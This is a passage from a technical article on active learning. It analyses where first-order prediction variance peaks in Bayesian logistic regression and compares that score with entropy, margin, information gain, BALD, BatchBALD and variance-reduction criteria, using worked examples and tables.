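where m = Φ(s / √(1 + v)). T is Owen's T function, an integral for which fast numerical routines exist. Multiplying a logistic regression's logit by √(π/8), and its variance by π/8, carries the expression over to the sigmoid approximately. It then gives 0.032, 0.137 and 0.044 for the last three rows of the table, within about 5% of numerical integration in each case. All three are much nearer than the first-order values.

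Not every closed form is an improvement. Daunizeau also proposes one for the variance of the sigmoid:

Var(p) ≈ m̃(1 − m̃)(1 − 1/√(1 + 3v/π²))

with m̃ the moderated output for the constant 3/π². It respects the limit of 0.25 and gives a reasonable 0.115 on the boundary at v = 8. At v = 0.625, however, it gives 0.021 instead of 0.030, a larger error than the first-order formula makes there. As v goes to zero it stays almost 40% too low on the boundary, whereas the first-order formula becomes exact.

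Some active learning methods already avoid the Taylor expansion. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe et al., 2025) computes the covariances between the predicted probabilities of different candidates, so that a batch does not fill up with near-duplicates. For two classes with Φ as the link, the calculation reduces to Gaussian integrals that have efficient approximations. For other models, the method estimates the covariances from functions sampled from the posterior. The estimated covariance matrix becomes degenerate if a batch has at least as many examples as there are samples, so the method stabilises it with a standard shrinkage estimator.

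When the batch contains a single example, their score is the sum of the logs of the class variances. With two classes, this gives the same ranking as prediction variance computed without linearisation. With more classes, the score depends on the product of the variances, whereas Schein and Ungar use the sum. One class with a probability near zero and almost no variance can therefore make the whole score low.

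The dimension of the integral also grows with the number of classes, since a softmax over C classes depends on C − 1 differences between logits. Sampling is then the simplest method, and it takes fairly little computation if we sample an example's C logits instead of all the weights.

Integrating over the Gaussian logit removes the error from the linear approximation but keeps any error in the Gaussian itself. In the four-point example, integrating over the exact posterior gives a variance of 0.032 at x = 0 and 0.026 at x = 4. The Gaussian logit gives 0.030 and 0.043, which reverses the order of the two inputs, because the Gaussian assigns too much probability to negative feature weights. The first-order formula gets the order right, but its values of 0.039 and 0.0023 differ by a factor of about 17, while the exact variances are nearly equal. Only the order matters for a learner that takes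 just the top of the ranking. A learner that uses the scores as training weights would get much closer to the right proportions by integrating over the Gaussian logit.

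## Where the variance is largest

The formula for prediction variance, p²(1 − p)²v, depends on both the predicted probability p and the logit variance v, which differs between examples. Chang and colleagues conclude from this formula that prediction variance is larger for examples closer to the decision boundary, but their conclusion is based on p²(1 − p)² alone. If it always held, a learner could pick the examples with probabilities nearest 0.5 without computing the covariance matrix.

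### The argument and its missing premise

To first order, the prediction variance is p²(1 − p)² times v, the variance of the logit. The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero on both sides. The prediction variance follows exactly the same pattern only if all the examples being compared have the same v. Chang and colleagues implicitly assume this when they describe the variance as proportional to p²(1 − p)².

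The table shows how much the third premise matters. Its last column gives the ratio of an example's logit variance to a boundary example's at which the two have equal scores.

| Probability | p²(1 − p)² | Logit variance needed to match the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.0441 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 7.7 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | about 640 times |

An example with a probability of 0.7 has higher prediction variance than one at the boundary if its logit variance is only 42% larger. Differences of that size are common even among similar inputs. At a probability of 0.99, only a very unfamiliar input could have enough logit variance to exceed the boundary example. The claim that variance is largest at the boundary is therefore fairly safe when comparing boundary examples with confident ones that resemble the training data, but unreliable across the broad middle range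 of probabilities.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the claim with a toy logistic regression on noisy two-dimensional data, where the examples near the boundary receive the largest weights. This fits the table, since the outliers these examples are meant to outrank lie well away from the boundary.

### One feature and an intercept

In the four-point example, the logit variance is 0.625 + 0.450x². The constant 0.625 comes from uncertainty in the intercept. The 0.450x² term comes from uncertainty in the feature weight, which has no effect at x = 0 and more effect the farther x is from 0.

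| x | Probability | Logit variance | Prediction variance (first order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.041 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.42 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 0.002 |

The values for negative x are the same by symmetry, so the boundary is a local minimum with a peak on either side, near x = ±0.84. The peaks are less than 7% higher, but every other input within about 1.28 of the boundary scores above it. Beyond that distance, scores are lower than at the boundary because the fall in p²(1 − p)² outweighs the rise in v.

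Labelling examples on the boundary makes the dip deeper. Suppose ten more labels arrive at x = 0, five for each class. They leave the MAP estimate unchanged and add 2.5 to the intercept's precision, so the intercept's variance falls from 0.625 to 0.244 while the feature weight's stays at 0.450. The score on the boundary drops to 0.015. The peaks move out to about x = ±1.31, where p is 0.79 or 0.21 and the score is 0.028, almost twice its value on the boundary. If a learner keeps choosing boundary examples on the assumption that their variance is high, that assumption will eventually be false.

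### One weight and no intercept

The claim fails completely if the intercept is fixed at zero. The logit is then wx, which is zero at x = 0 for every weight w, so the probability there is always 0.5 and its variance is zero. Such models are common. For example, a model that predicts which of two items someone will prefer from the differences between their features gives two identical items a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights are. This pair lies on the decision boundary, but its label gives no information about the weights.

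With one weight, v is proportional to x², and therefore to the squared logit a². The prediction variance is proportional to

a²p²(1 − p)²

Without an intercept, the prediction variance is largest where the derivative of its logarithm is zero. This gives 2p − 1 = 1/a, so a = ±1.54, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. In the four-point example, removing the intercept doesn't change the estimated feature weight or its variance, because the MAP intercept was zero and S was diagonal. The prediction variance then rises from 0 at the decision boundary to a maximum of 0.022 near x = ±1.53.

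The same two probabilities appear in a classical result from experimental design. A D-optimal design chooses inputs to maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible parameter values. For a logistic regression with an intercept and one feature, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the D-optimal design as half the measurements at a logit of −1.5434 and half at 1.5434, where the probabilities are 0.176 and 0.824.

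The agreement is exact. If the feature is measured in units that make its weight 1, with half the measurements at a and half at −a, the information matrix per measurement is diagonal, with entries p(1 − p) for the intercept and p(1 − p)a² for the feature weight. Its determinant is their product, a²p²(1 − p)², which is the function above.

The two problems are still different. The D-optimal design is for estimating two parameters, so it is a compromise between the boundary, where a label is most informative about the intercept, and a logit of about ±2.40, where it is most informative about the feature weight. Without an intercept, the most informative inputs are those at ±2.40, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Labeling an input at ±1.54, where prediction variance is highest, would therefore reduce the uncertainty about the model's only weight less than labeling one at ±2.40.

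Optimal designs can have points on both sides of the boundary under criteria other than the determinant, too. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that for two-parameter logistic models, optimal designs over a range symmetric about the boundary need only two points, placed symmetrically. If the available inputs all lie on one side, two points still suffice, and one of them can be the input nearest the boundary.

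All these designs assume that the parameters are roughly known. Atkinson and Woods show how inefficient a design can be when the assumed values are wrong. If the experimenter assumes a feature weight of 0.5, the design points are x = ±3.09. If the weight is really 2, the probabilities at those points are within 0.003 of 0 or 1, and the design's efficiency is 5.7%, so it needs about 17 times as many measurements as the best design for the same precision. Prediction variance has the same weakness because it is computed with probabilities from the current MAP estimate, which may be poor in the first rounds of active learning.

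### A second feature

With two or more features, the boundary is no longer a single point, and examples on it can have very different variances. If we add a second feature to the four-point example and it is zero in all four labelled examples, its weight keeps its prior mean of 0 and prior variance of 1. The boundary is then the line where the first feature is zero. At a distance t from the origin along this line, the probability is still 0.5, but the logit variance is 0.625 + t².

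| Distance t along the boundary | Logit variance | First-order formula | Integration over the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 4.625 | 0.289 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 100.6 | 6.29 | 0.21 |

The formula's values grow without limit, while the values from integration approach the ceiling of 0.25. The more distant input ranks higher in both columns.

Labelled examples with a nonzero second feature would slow the growth but not stop it. Moving a distance t in any fixed direction adds a term proportional to t² to x'Sx, with a positive coefficient because the posterior variance is positive in every direction. With at least two features, the model's boundary is unbounded, so the formula has no maximum unless the inputs are limited. In any direction away from the boundary, the logit grows in proportion to t and p²(1 − p)² decays exponentially, so the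 formula tends to zero.

Experimental designers run into the same difficulty. With one feature, they can ignore extreme inputs because the outcomes are nearly certain. With two, as Atkinson and Woods point out, an input can be arbitrarily extreme and still have a probability of 0.5, so the designer has to set bounds on the region. Their example has two features between −1 and 1, both with weight 1, and a true intercept of zero. The D-optimal design uses the four corners of the square. The two opposite corners with a probability of 0.5 get 29.6% of the measurements each, and the other two, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, get 20.4% each. The centre of the square gets none, although its probability is also 0.5.

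In active learning, the choice is limited to examples in the pool, and ranking them by prediction variance will tend to pick outliers near the decision boundary. In a spam filter, these might be emails full of words that never appeared in a labelled email. The weights of those words are still zero at the MAP estimate, so the words do not move the logit away from the boundary, but each adds its full prior variance to v. Whether such emails are worth labelling depends on how many others in the pool use the same words, which prediction variance does not measure.

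### The condition for a peak

A single condition covers the first two cases. Move an input along a straight line that crosses the boundary, and treat v as a function of the logit a. The logarithm of the first-order variance is 2 log p + 2 log(1 − p) + log v. Since p has derivative p(1 − p) in a, the derivative of the whole is

2(1 − 2p) + v′/v

where v′ is the rate at which the logit variance changes with the logit. At a peak this is zero, so

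p = ½ + v′/(4v)

If v is constant, the prediction variance peaks at a predicted probability of 0.5, as Chang and colleagues expected. If v rises at a rate of 40% per unit of logit, the peak is at 0.6. With one weight and no intercept, v′/v is 2/a, and the condition gives 0.82 again.

On the boundary the first term is zero, so the variance always increases towards the side with the higher logit variance, which is usually the side with fewer labelled examples. If a spam filter was trained on nearly all legitimate emails, the highest scores will tend to go to emails with a predicted spam probability somewhat above 50%.

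If the labelled data are balanced, v′ can be zero at the boundary, which is then either a peak or a dip, depending on the second derivative. At the boundary, the second derivative of 2 log p + 2 log(1 − p) is −1 and that of log v is v″/v, so the boundary is a peak if v″ is less than v and a dip if it is more. In the four-point example, v″ is 0.89 and v is 0.625, which is why there was a dip.

For one feature and an intercept, with data symmetric around the boundary and enough labels to make the prior negligible, this becomes a condition on the labelled examples. Write the logit variance as v₀ + v₁a². The intercept's variance v₀ is 1/Σp(1 − p), and v₁ is 1/Σp(1 − p)a². Then v″ is 2v₁, and the boundary is a peak if

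Σp(1 − p)a² / Σp(1 − p) > 2

The left side is the average squared logit of the labelled examples, weighted by p(1 − p). If the classes overlap so heavily that every labelled example has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, no squared logit exceeds 2 and the variance dips at the boundary. For the D-optimal design, the average is 1.54², or 2.38, and the variance peaks at the boundary. Chang and colleagues' claim is therefore more likely to hold when the labelled examples extend far to both sides of the boundary than when they cluster near it.

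Adding more data of the same kind does not change this. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) recalls the classical result that when the data can identify a model's parameters, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. If every logit variance shrinks at that rate, their ratios stay the same, and so does the position of the peak.

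### Confident predictions far from the data

In the four-point example, the linearisation error is much worse further out than at x = 4. At x = 10, five times as far out as the furthest labelled point, the logit is about 10 and its variance is about 46, but the first-order formula gives a prediction variance below 10⁻⁷.

As an input moves outwards, the formula's value tends to zero but the full variance does not. Very far out, the predicted probability is nearly 1 if the feature weight is positive and nearly 0 if it is negative, so the variance tends to q(1 − q), where q is the posterior probability that the weight is positive. Under the Gaussian approximation, q is 0.933 and the limit is 0.062, twice the boundary value obtained by integrating over the logit. Under the exact posterior, q is about 0.965 and the limit is 0.034, slightly above the boundary's 0.032, so an input extremely far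 from the data is about as uncertain as one on the boundary, but the formula ranks it last.

Neural networks give many confident predictions of this kind. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, and its logits change linearly from then on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that moving almost any input far from the data, by multiplying it by a large enough number, brings the probability of one class as close to 1 as desired. The result requires that no two classes have the same linear function in any region.

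That theorem is about a single trained network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study what happens with a Gaussian over the weights of a two-class network. They use the moderated output, which divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8). Far out, the logit and the square root both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough for this. The limit is then at most

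σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where μ is the mean of those weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. In the four-point example the bound is 0.92.

The bound can also be very close to 1. With a weight of 1 and a variance of 0.01, which a few hundred informative labels might give, it differs from 1 only in the seventh decimal place. This confidence is justified if the linear trend continues outside the training data, because the sign of the weight is well established. If the trend does not continue, the confidence is a mistake, but the posterior over the weights does not reflect this because every weight vector in it assumes the same linear form.

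In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig trace the remaining overconfidence to the growth rate of v. They add a random function to the network's logits whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. Far from the data, the logit then becomes small relative to its standard deviation, and the averaged prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes, the prediction variance integrated over the logit would approach its maximum of 0.25. The first-order formula would still go to zero, because the added function doesn't change the MAP logit and the exponential decay of p(1 − p) outweighs cubic growth as well as quadratic. The remedy proposed by Hein and colleagues does change the trained network, by adding inputs far from the data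 to the training objective and penalising confident predictions on them. This would keep p(1 − p) from vanishing there.

Estimating the variance from several networks avoids the linearisation, but the estimate can still level off for extreme inputs. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, consider a set of ReLU networks, such as an ensemble trained from different starting points or samples from an approximate posterior. They prove that as one feature of an input grows without limit, the class variance (the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes) converges to a fixed value. The highest class probability, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and an estimate of the information gain also converge to fixed values. The proof assumes that in the outermost region every logit of every network responds to every feature.

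The fixed value that the score converges to can still be high. If 93% of the networks become certain of one class and 7% of the other, the variance of each class's probability converges to 0.065, which is higher than for many inputs near the data. If they all become certain of the same class, it converges to zero. Ulmer and Cinà likewise suggest that this value depends on how much the networks disagree. In their plots for a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, single networks and ordinary ensembles show large regions of constant uncertainty extending outwards. The effect is weaker for an ensemble trained to keep its members different. The exceptions lie along the decision boundaries, where moving outwards does not push the prediction towards either class, much as with the second feature above.

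The logit variance itself is a better sign of unfamiliarity, because the sigmoid cannot flatten it. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) proves a lower bound on it for models with a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. Far enough from the training data, v is at least

λ(cd − R)²

where d is the distance from the input to the nearest training example, λ is again the smallest eigenvalue of S, R is the length of the longest feature vector in the training set, and c is the smallest factor by which the network can shrink a distance when it turns inputs into features. The last quantity is the weak point. An ordinary network can give a strange input nearly the same features as a familiar one, in which case c is close to zero and the bound says nothing. The paper constrains the network's layers to prevent this. On data from the video service of the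 app WeChat, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions and fell steadily as their histories grew.

### The accurate version of the claim

Chang and colleagues' claim that prediction variance is higher closer to the boundary is correct to first order for examples with equal logit variance v. When logit variances differ, an example with probability p outranks one on the boundary if its logit variance is more than 1/(16p²(1 − p)²) times as large. Along a line across the boundary, the peak shifts from p = 0.5 towards higher logit variance and satisfies p = ½ + v′/(4v), where v′ is the derivative of v with respect to the logit. Along the boundary, prediction variance depends only on v and is highest where the data constrain the logit least. For confident predictions far from the data, the formula gives near-zero values because the sigmoid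 is flat at the MAP estimate, so these values are a poor guide to how well the data constrain the model there.

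## How prediction variance differs from margin, entropy and information gain

Margin, entropy and information gain are alternatives to prediction variance for choosing examples. In logistic regression, all three are functions of the predicted probability p and the logit variance v, so they are easy to compare.

### Margin and entropy

The margin is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and a learner that uses it labels the example with the smallest gap. With two classes, the margin is |2p − 1|. The entropy of the predicted label is

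H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For two classes, entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The lecture slides *Active Learning* list a third score of this kind, least confidence, which is one minus the highest class probability.

With two classes, margin, entropy and confidence depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank a pool identically. With more classes they can disagree. For example, an example with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a smaller margin than one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the second has higher entropy and lower confidence.

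Margin and entropy don't use the prediction variance v when they are computed from the MAP probability. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes an extreme case where every candidate model predicts equal probabilities for two classes. The entropy is then one bit, but the information gain is zero because the models agree. A Bayesian learner can instead compute entropy from the moderated output, which depends on v everywhere except on the decision boundary.

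### MacKay's objections to sampling on the boundary

In his 1992 paper on classification networks, MacKay gave three reasons against choosing examples on the decision boundary. The learner keeps sampling there even where the boundary is already well determined, it does not discover new boundaries elsewhere, and the rule does not account for how much a label would influence the model.

The first objection does not apply to prediction variance, because v falls as labels accumulate. In the four-point example, ten extra labels at x = 0 cut the prediction variance there from 0.039 to 0.015, while the entropy stayed at 0.693.

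Prediction variance only partly addresses the second objection. An unexplored stretch of the current boundary has a large v and therefore a high score. But an undiscovered boundary may lie in a region that the model classifies confidently, where the first-order formula is close to zero. This objection matters mainly for neural networks, because a logistic regression has only one flat boundary.

The third objection still applies to prediction variance, which measures only the uncertainty of one prediction. Information gain measures a training example's influence, but only on the weights. Expected predictive information gain and other criteria computed over the whole pool measure the example's influence on predictions.

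### Deriving information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the parameter posterior when the learner sees a label. The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log det S plus a constant, or equivalently −½ log det S⁻¹ plus a constant. A new label adds p(1 − p)xx' to the precision S⁻¹. If the MAP estimate stays where it is, the entropy falls by

½ log det(S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)xx') − ½ log det S⁻¹ = ½ log det(I + p(1 − p)Sxx')

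The matrix Sxx' has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is x'Sx, which is v. The determinant is therefore 1 + p(1 − p)v, and

information gain ≈ ½ log(1 + p(1 − p)v)

Kirsch and Gal (2022) derive the general version for batches in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*. They point out that if a learner reweights labelled data by this score, the labels help only through the MAP estimate, because the added precision does not depend on them.

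The logarithm does not affect the ranking, so information gain ranks examples by p(1 − p)v and prediction variance ranks them by p²(1 − p)²v. The extra factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, so information gain depends on the prediction variance divided by the label's variance, which is a signal-to-noise ratio.

Information gain has one fewer factor of p(1 − p) than prediction variance, so its highest scores go to examples further from the boundary. Along a line across the boundary, information gain peaks where p = ½ + v′/(2v), and prediction variance peaks where p = ½ + v′/(4v). In the four-point example, information gain peaks near x = ±1.9, where the more probable class has a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.70 at the peaks of prediction variance.

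### Three candidates

Suppose a pool contains three candidates. A lies on the decision boundary and has a moderately uncertain logit. B has a fairly confident prediction but a very uncertain logit. C also lies on the boundary, but in a region where earlier labels have determined the logit quite well.

| Candidate | p | v | Entropy | Prediction variance (first order) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
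| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.325 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A and C have the same entropy, although A's prediction variance is five times as high as C's. Prediction variance ranks A first, but information gain ranks B first because A's label is as random as a coin flip, which makes a single label weak evidence about the weights. A's prediction variance is 12.5% of its label's variance, compared with 22.5% for B.

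Labelling the example with the highest prediction variance also need not reduce that variance the most. Labelling an example divides its own logit variance v by 1 + p(1 − p)v. A's prediction variance would fall by 11%, or 0.0035, and B's by 18%, or 0.0037. B is therefore a slightly better choice even for reducing a candidate's own variance.

Part of the disagreement over A and B comes from the linear approximation, because B's logit variance is large. Integrating over the Gaussian logit gives prediction variances of 0.025 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.006 for C, so prediction variance also ranks B first. If every v were ten times smaller, the scores would still disagree after integration. The prediction variance would be 0.0030 for A and 0.0024 for B, while B's information gain would be nearly twice A's.

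Information gain can also do without the linear approximation. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use the fact that the information a label gives about the parameters equals the information the parameters give about the label. This turns the score into

H(m) − E[H(p)]

where m is the average of p over the posterior. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is large when plausible parameter values give confident but conflicting predictions, which is why they named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. For A, B and C it gives 0.053, 0.115 and 0.012 nats, in the same order as the formula.

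The Gaussian approximation can be a bigger source of error. Houlsby and colleagues tested their score on Gaussian process classifiers, which put a prior on the function from inputs to scores instead of on a list of weights. Measured against extensive simulation, the approximation error was about 42% with the Laplace approximation and 7.5% with expectation propagation, another way of fitting a Gaussian to the posterior. An error that large could change the ranking of candidates unless it were about the same for all of them.

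### Why the two scores agree in regression

Prediction variance and information gain give the same ranking in regression with constant noise. *Some Properties of Expected Information Gain* (Zhang, 2026) shows this for Gaussian processes. With noise variance σ² and prediction variance k, the gain from one observation is ½ log(1 + k/σ²), which rises with k. The rankings can differ if the noise varies between inputs, as it always does in classification, because a label with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

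Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that the variance of the predicted probabilities is nevertheless a good stand-in for information gain. They expand the logarithms in the BALD formula and find that the leading term is the variance summed over the classes. But their expansion replaces log p with p − 1, which is accurate only near p = 1. Expanding around the average prediction m instead gives, for two classes,

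information gain ≈ Var(p) / (2m(1 − m))

Both expansions give twice the variance at m = 0.5. At m = 0.9, the first still gives twice the variance, while the second gives 5.6 times the variance. Variance is therefore a good substitute for information gain among examples with similar average predictions, but it undervalues examples with confident predictions.

### Squared error, log error and wrong answers

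Each score also corresponds to a way of measuring errors. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected fall in error from learning the true class probabilities. If the error is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, this fall is the prediction variance summed over the classes. If the error is the negative log of the probability predicted for the correct label, the fall is the information gain. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, make the same distinction among criteria that measure how much new data would reduce uncertainty.

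With log error, the benefit of knowing the weights when predicting an example equals the information that its label gives about the weights. With squared error, the two can differ. Prediction variance measures the benefit of knowing the weights, so using it to choose which examples to label relies on the assumption that the examples that would benefit most also have the most informative labels. This assumption can fail, as it does for candidates A and B.

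Hofman and colleagues also try a third measure of error, which counts only whether the most probable class is correct. This score is zero if all plausible models agree on the top class, however much their probabilities differ. Integrating over the Gaussian logit gives 0.13 for A, 0.026 for B and 0.062 for C. C now ranks above B because C is on the boundary, where even a small change in the logit can change the predicted class.

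In their active learning experiments on small images, including handwritten digits, tissue and blood cells, this third score needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. This is evidence against using either prediction variance or information gain when accuracy is the goal. Information gain was best at recognising unfamiliar images. With a Laplace approximation and unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, it ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the variance and 80.8% for the third score.

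How the learner computes its probabilities may matter more than the choice of score. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) compares entropy and BALD with Mean STD, the standard deviation of each class's predicted probability, averaged over the classes. With two classes, Mean STD ranks examples in the same order as prediction variance without linearisation. *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022) tests all three scores on the Tiny ImageNet photographs. On a summary of accuracy over the labelling rounds, BALD scored 0.262, random choice 0.258 and Mean STD 0.251. Entropy scored 0.234 when computed from a single prediction, but 0.263 when computed from probabilities averaged over several runs with random parts of the network switched off.

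### Expected gradient length

Expected gradient length scores an example by how strongly its label would pull on the weights in the next training step. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1)x for label 1 and px for label 0, with lengths (1 − p)‖x‖ and p‖x‖. Weighting each length by the probability of its label gives

p(1 − p)‖x‖ + (1 − p)p‖x‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖x‖

If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, v is proportional to ‖x‖². The square of this score is then proportional to p²(1 − p)²v, so the score ranks examples exactly as prediction variance does. This holds before any labels arrive, when S is the prior covariance.

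Kirsch and Gal note that later work uses the expected squared length instead. In logistic regression this is p(1 − p)‖x‖², which under the same condition ranks examples in the same order as information gain. Which of the two scores the method matches therefore depends on whether the length is squared before averaging.

Once labels have made S uneven, both versions can misrank examples because they ignore what the model has already learned. In the earlier spam filter, an email with both "free" and "winner" has a longer feature vector than an email with only one of them, so near the boundary its expected gradient length is about 40% greater. But its logit variance is less than a sixth as large, so prediction variance correctly ranks it lower.

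### Labels or probabilities in a batch

Choosing the highest-scoring examples can fill a batch with near-copies. *BatchBALD* (2019) addresses this by computing the information gain from all the batch's labels together. In a test on repeated handwritten digits, BatchBALD reached 90% accuracy with 100 labels, however many copies the pool contained. BALD, which scores examples separately, needed 120 labels with no repetition and 300 with four repetitions. BatchBALD also outperformed Mean STD with batches of ten, but that comparison partly reflects the advantage of joint scoring.

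Ober and colleagues argue that BatchBALD still mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In their toy problem, BatchBALD has to choose two inputs for a Gaussian process classifier, and it chooses the same one twice. They attribute this to high label noise around that input, which keeps the joint entropy of the two labels high. Their alternative drops the labels and uses the covariances between predicted probabilities described earlier. It chooses the batch whose covariance matrix has the largest log determinant. Uncertainty about the probabilities is purely epistemic, since enough data would remove it. On the toy problem, this criterion chooses two different inputs.

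The Gaussian formula shows how the repetition arises. Suppose the pool contains many copies of candidate B, each with an independently drawn label, and the errors in A's and B's logits are uncorrelated. With p held fixed, the first five copies of B add 0.101, 0.084, 0.072, 0.063 and 0.056 nats. A adds 0.059, so a learner that builds its batch one example at a time takes four copies of B before it takes A. Under the criterion of Ober and colleagues, a second copy of B makes the covariance matrix singular and its log determinant minus infinity, so the learner takes A after the first copy of B.

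The criticism that BatchBALD mixes the two uncertainties seems too strong. The calculation counts only information about the weights, and a second noisy label does add some. BatchBALD goes wrong if the copies' labels are not independent, for example because an annotator would give the same answer to the same image every time. The alternative errs in the other direction because it treats a probability as directly observable and ignores label noise. It would never request a second label for an identical example, even if one would help.

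Ober and colleagues tested both criteria on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting from 50 random labels and repeating each experiment five times. With batches of 10 and 50, their criterion gave higher accuracy and ran much faster. Exact BatchBALD must consider every combination of labels, ten billion for a batch of ten, so in practice it relies on sampling. When examples were chosen one at a time, which rules out redundancy within a batch, their criterion was only marginally better. Of these comparisons, the single-example test is the closest to comparing prediction variance with information gain, but a marginal difference over five runs on one dataset is weak evidence.

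There seems to be no published reply to their argument. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), a later paper on choosing batches within a budget, keeps the standard view that BatchBALD's score is epistemic because it subtracts the aleatoric part from the joint entropy.

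## Choosing which examples to label

An active learner can use prediction variance to choose either the example with the highest variance or the example whose label would most reduce the variance summed over the pool. Both rules favour uncertain examples, but only the second accounts for how a label changes the predictions for other examples, and some labels change them much more than others.

### How one label changes the other variances

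Take a candidate with features x, predicted probability p and logit variance v. Its label adds p(1 − p)xx' to the precision S⁻¹. If the MAP estimate stays where it is, a standard identity called the matrix inversion lemma gives the new covariance matrix:

S_new = S − Sxx'S / (1/(p(1 − p)) + v)

Multiplying S_new by S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)xx' gives the identity matrix, which confirms the formula. Statisticians call this change to S a rank-one update because Sxx'S has rank one. With d features, the update takes about d² operations, whereas inverting the new precision matrix from scratch takes about d³.

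Now take any other example, with features z and predicted probability q. Its logit variance falls from z'Sz to z'S_new z, a fall of

c² / (1/(p(1 − p)) + v), where c = z'Sx

and its prediction variance falls by q²(1 − q)² times this amount. The number c is the covariance between the two logits. It is large, with either sign, when both logits depend on the same uncertain weights. If it is zero, the candidate's label does nothing for the other example, however uncertain both of them are.

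The term 1/(p(1 − p)) acts as a noise variance, because labeling a candidate changes the covariance matrix as much as measuring its logit directly with noise of that variance would. The variance is 4 on the decision boundary and about 101 at a probability of 0.99. Cohn derived the same expression for regression networks, with the variance of the actual noise in place of 1/(p(1 − p)).

To find the total fall over the pool, a learner doesn't have to visit every pair of examples. It can first compute the matrix M = Σ q²(1 − q)² zz', summed over the pool, and then score each candidate by

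x'SMSx / (1/(p(1 − p)) + v)

Cohn uses the same shortcut. He also tried to save time by keeping only the diagonal of the information matrix, or blocks along it, but the learner then failed to generate reasonable training sets. This is unsurprising, because c depends on the covariances between weights.

Cohn also compared the predicted falls in variance with the actual ones, using a network with 20 hidden units that learned to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. The two agreed fairly well, but reducing the variance did not reliably reduce the error. When the learner could query any pair of angles, its variance fell as low as with an evenly spaced grid of queries, but its error levelled off at about twice the asymptotic limit. Cohn attributed this to bias, the part of the error that variance leaves out. The method did much better when the arm could move only a little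 between queries. A learner that explored at random would then have needed about 3,380 examples to match the error of the variance-reducing learner after 100.

### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose the pool in the four-point example contains the inputs x = −2, 0 and 2. Their prediction variances are 0.026, 0.039 and 0.026, a total of 0.091. The table shows how much the variance at each pool point falls after labeling x = 2, x = 0 or x = 0.85, the last of which is close to the input with the highest variance of all.

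| Labelled input | Its own variance | Fall at x = −2 | Fall at x = 0 | Fall at x = 2 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.026 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |
| x = 0.85 | 0.042 | 0.0000 | 0.0043 | 0.0036 | 0.0079 |
| x = 0 | 0.039 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 | 0.0009 | 0.0071 |

Labeling the input at x = 2 reduces the total the most, even though that input has the lowest variance of the three. Its logit depends heavily on the feature weight, so its label also improves the prediction at x = −2, on the far side of the boundary. A label at x = 0 reduces uncertainty only about the intercept. A label at x = 0.85 has almost no effect at x = −2, because the intercept's contribution to the covariance between the two logits (0.625) nearly cancels the feature weight's contribution (−0.765).

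In this small, regular example, a learner that can choose only from the pool loses little by using the simpler highest-variance rule, which picks x = 0 and gets 83% of the best available reduction.

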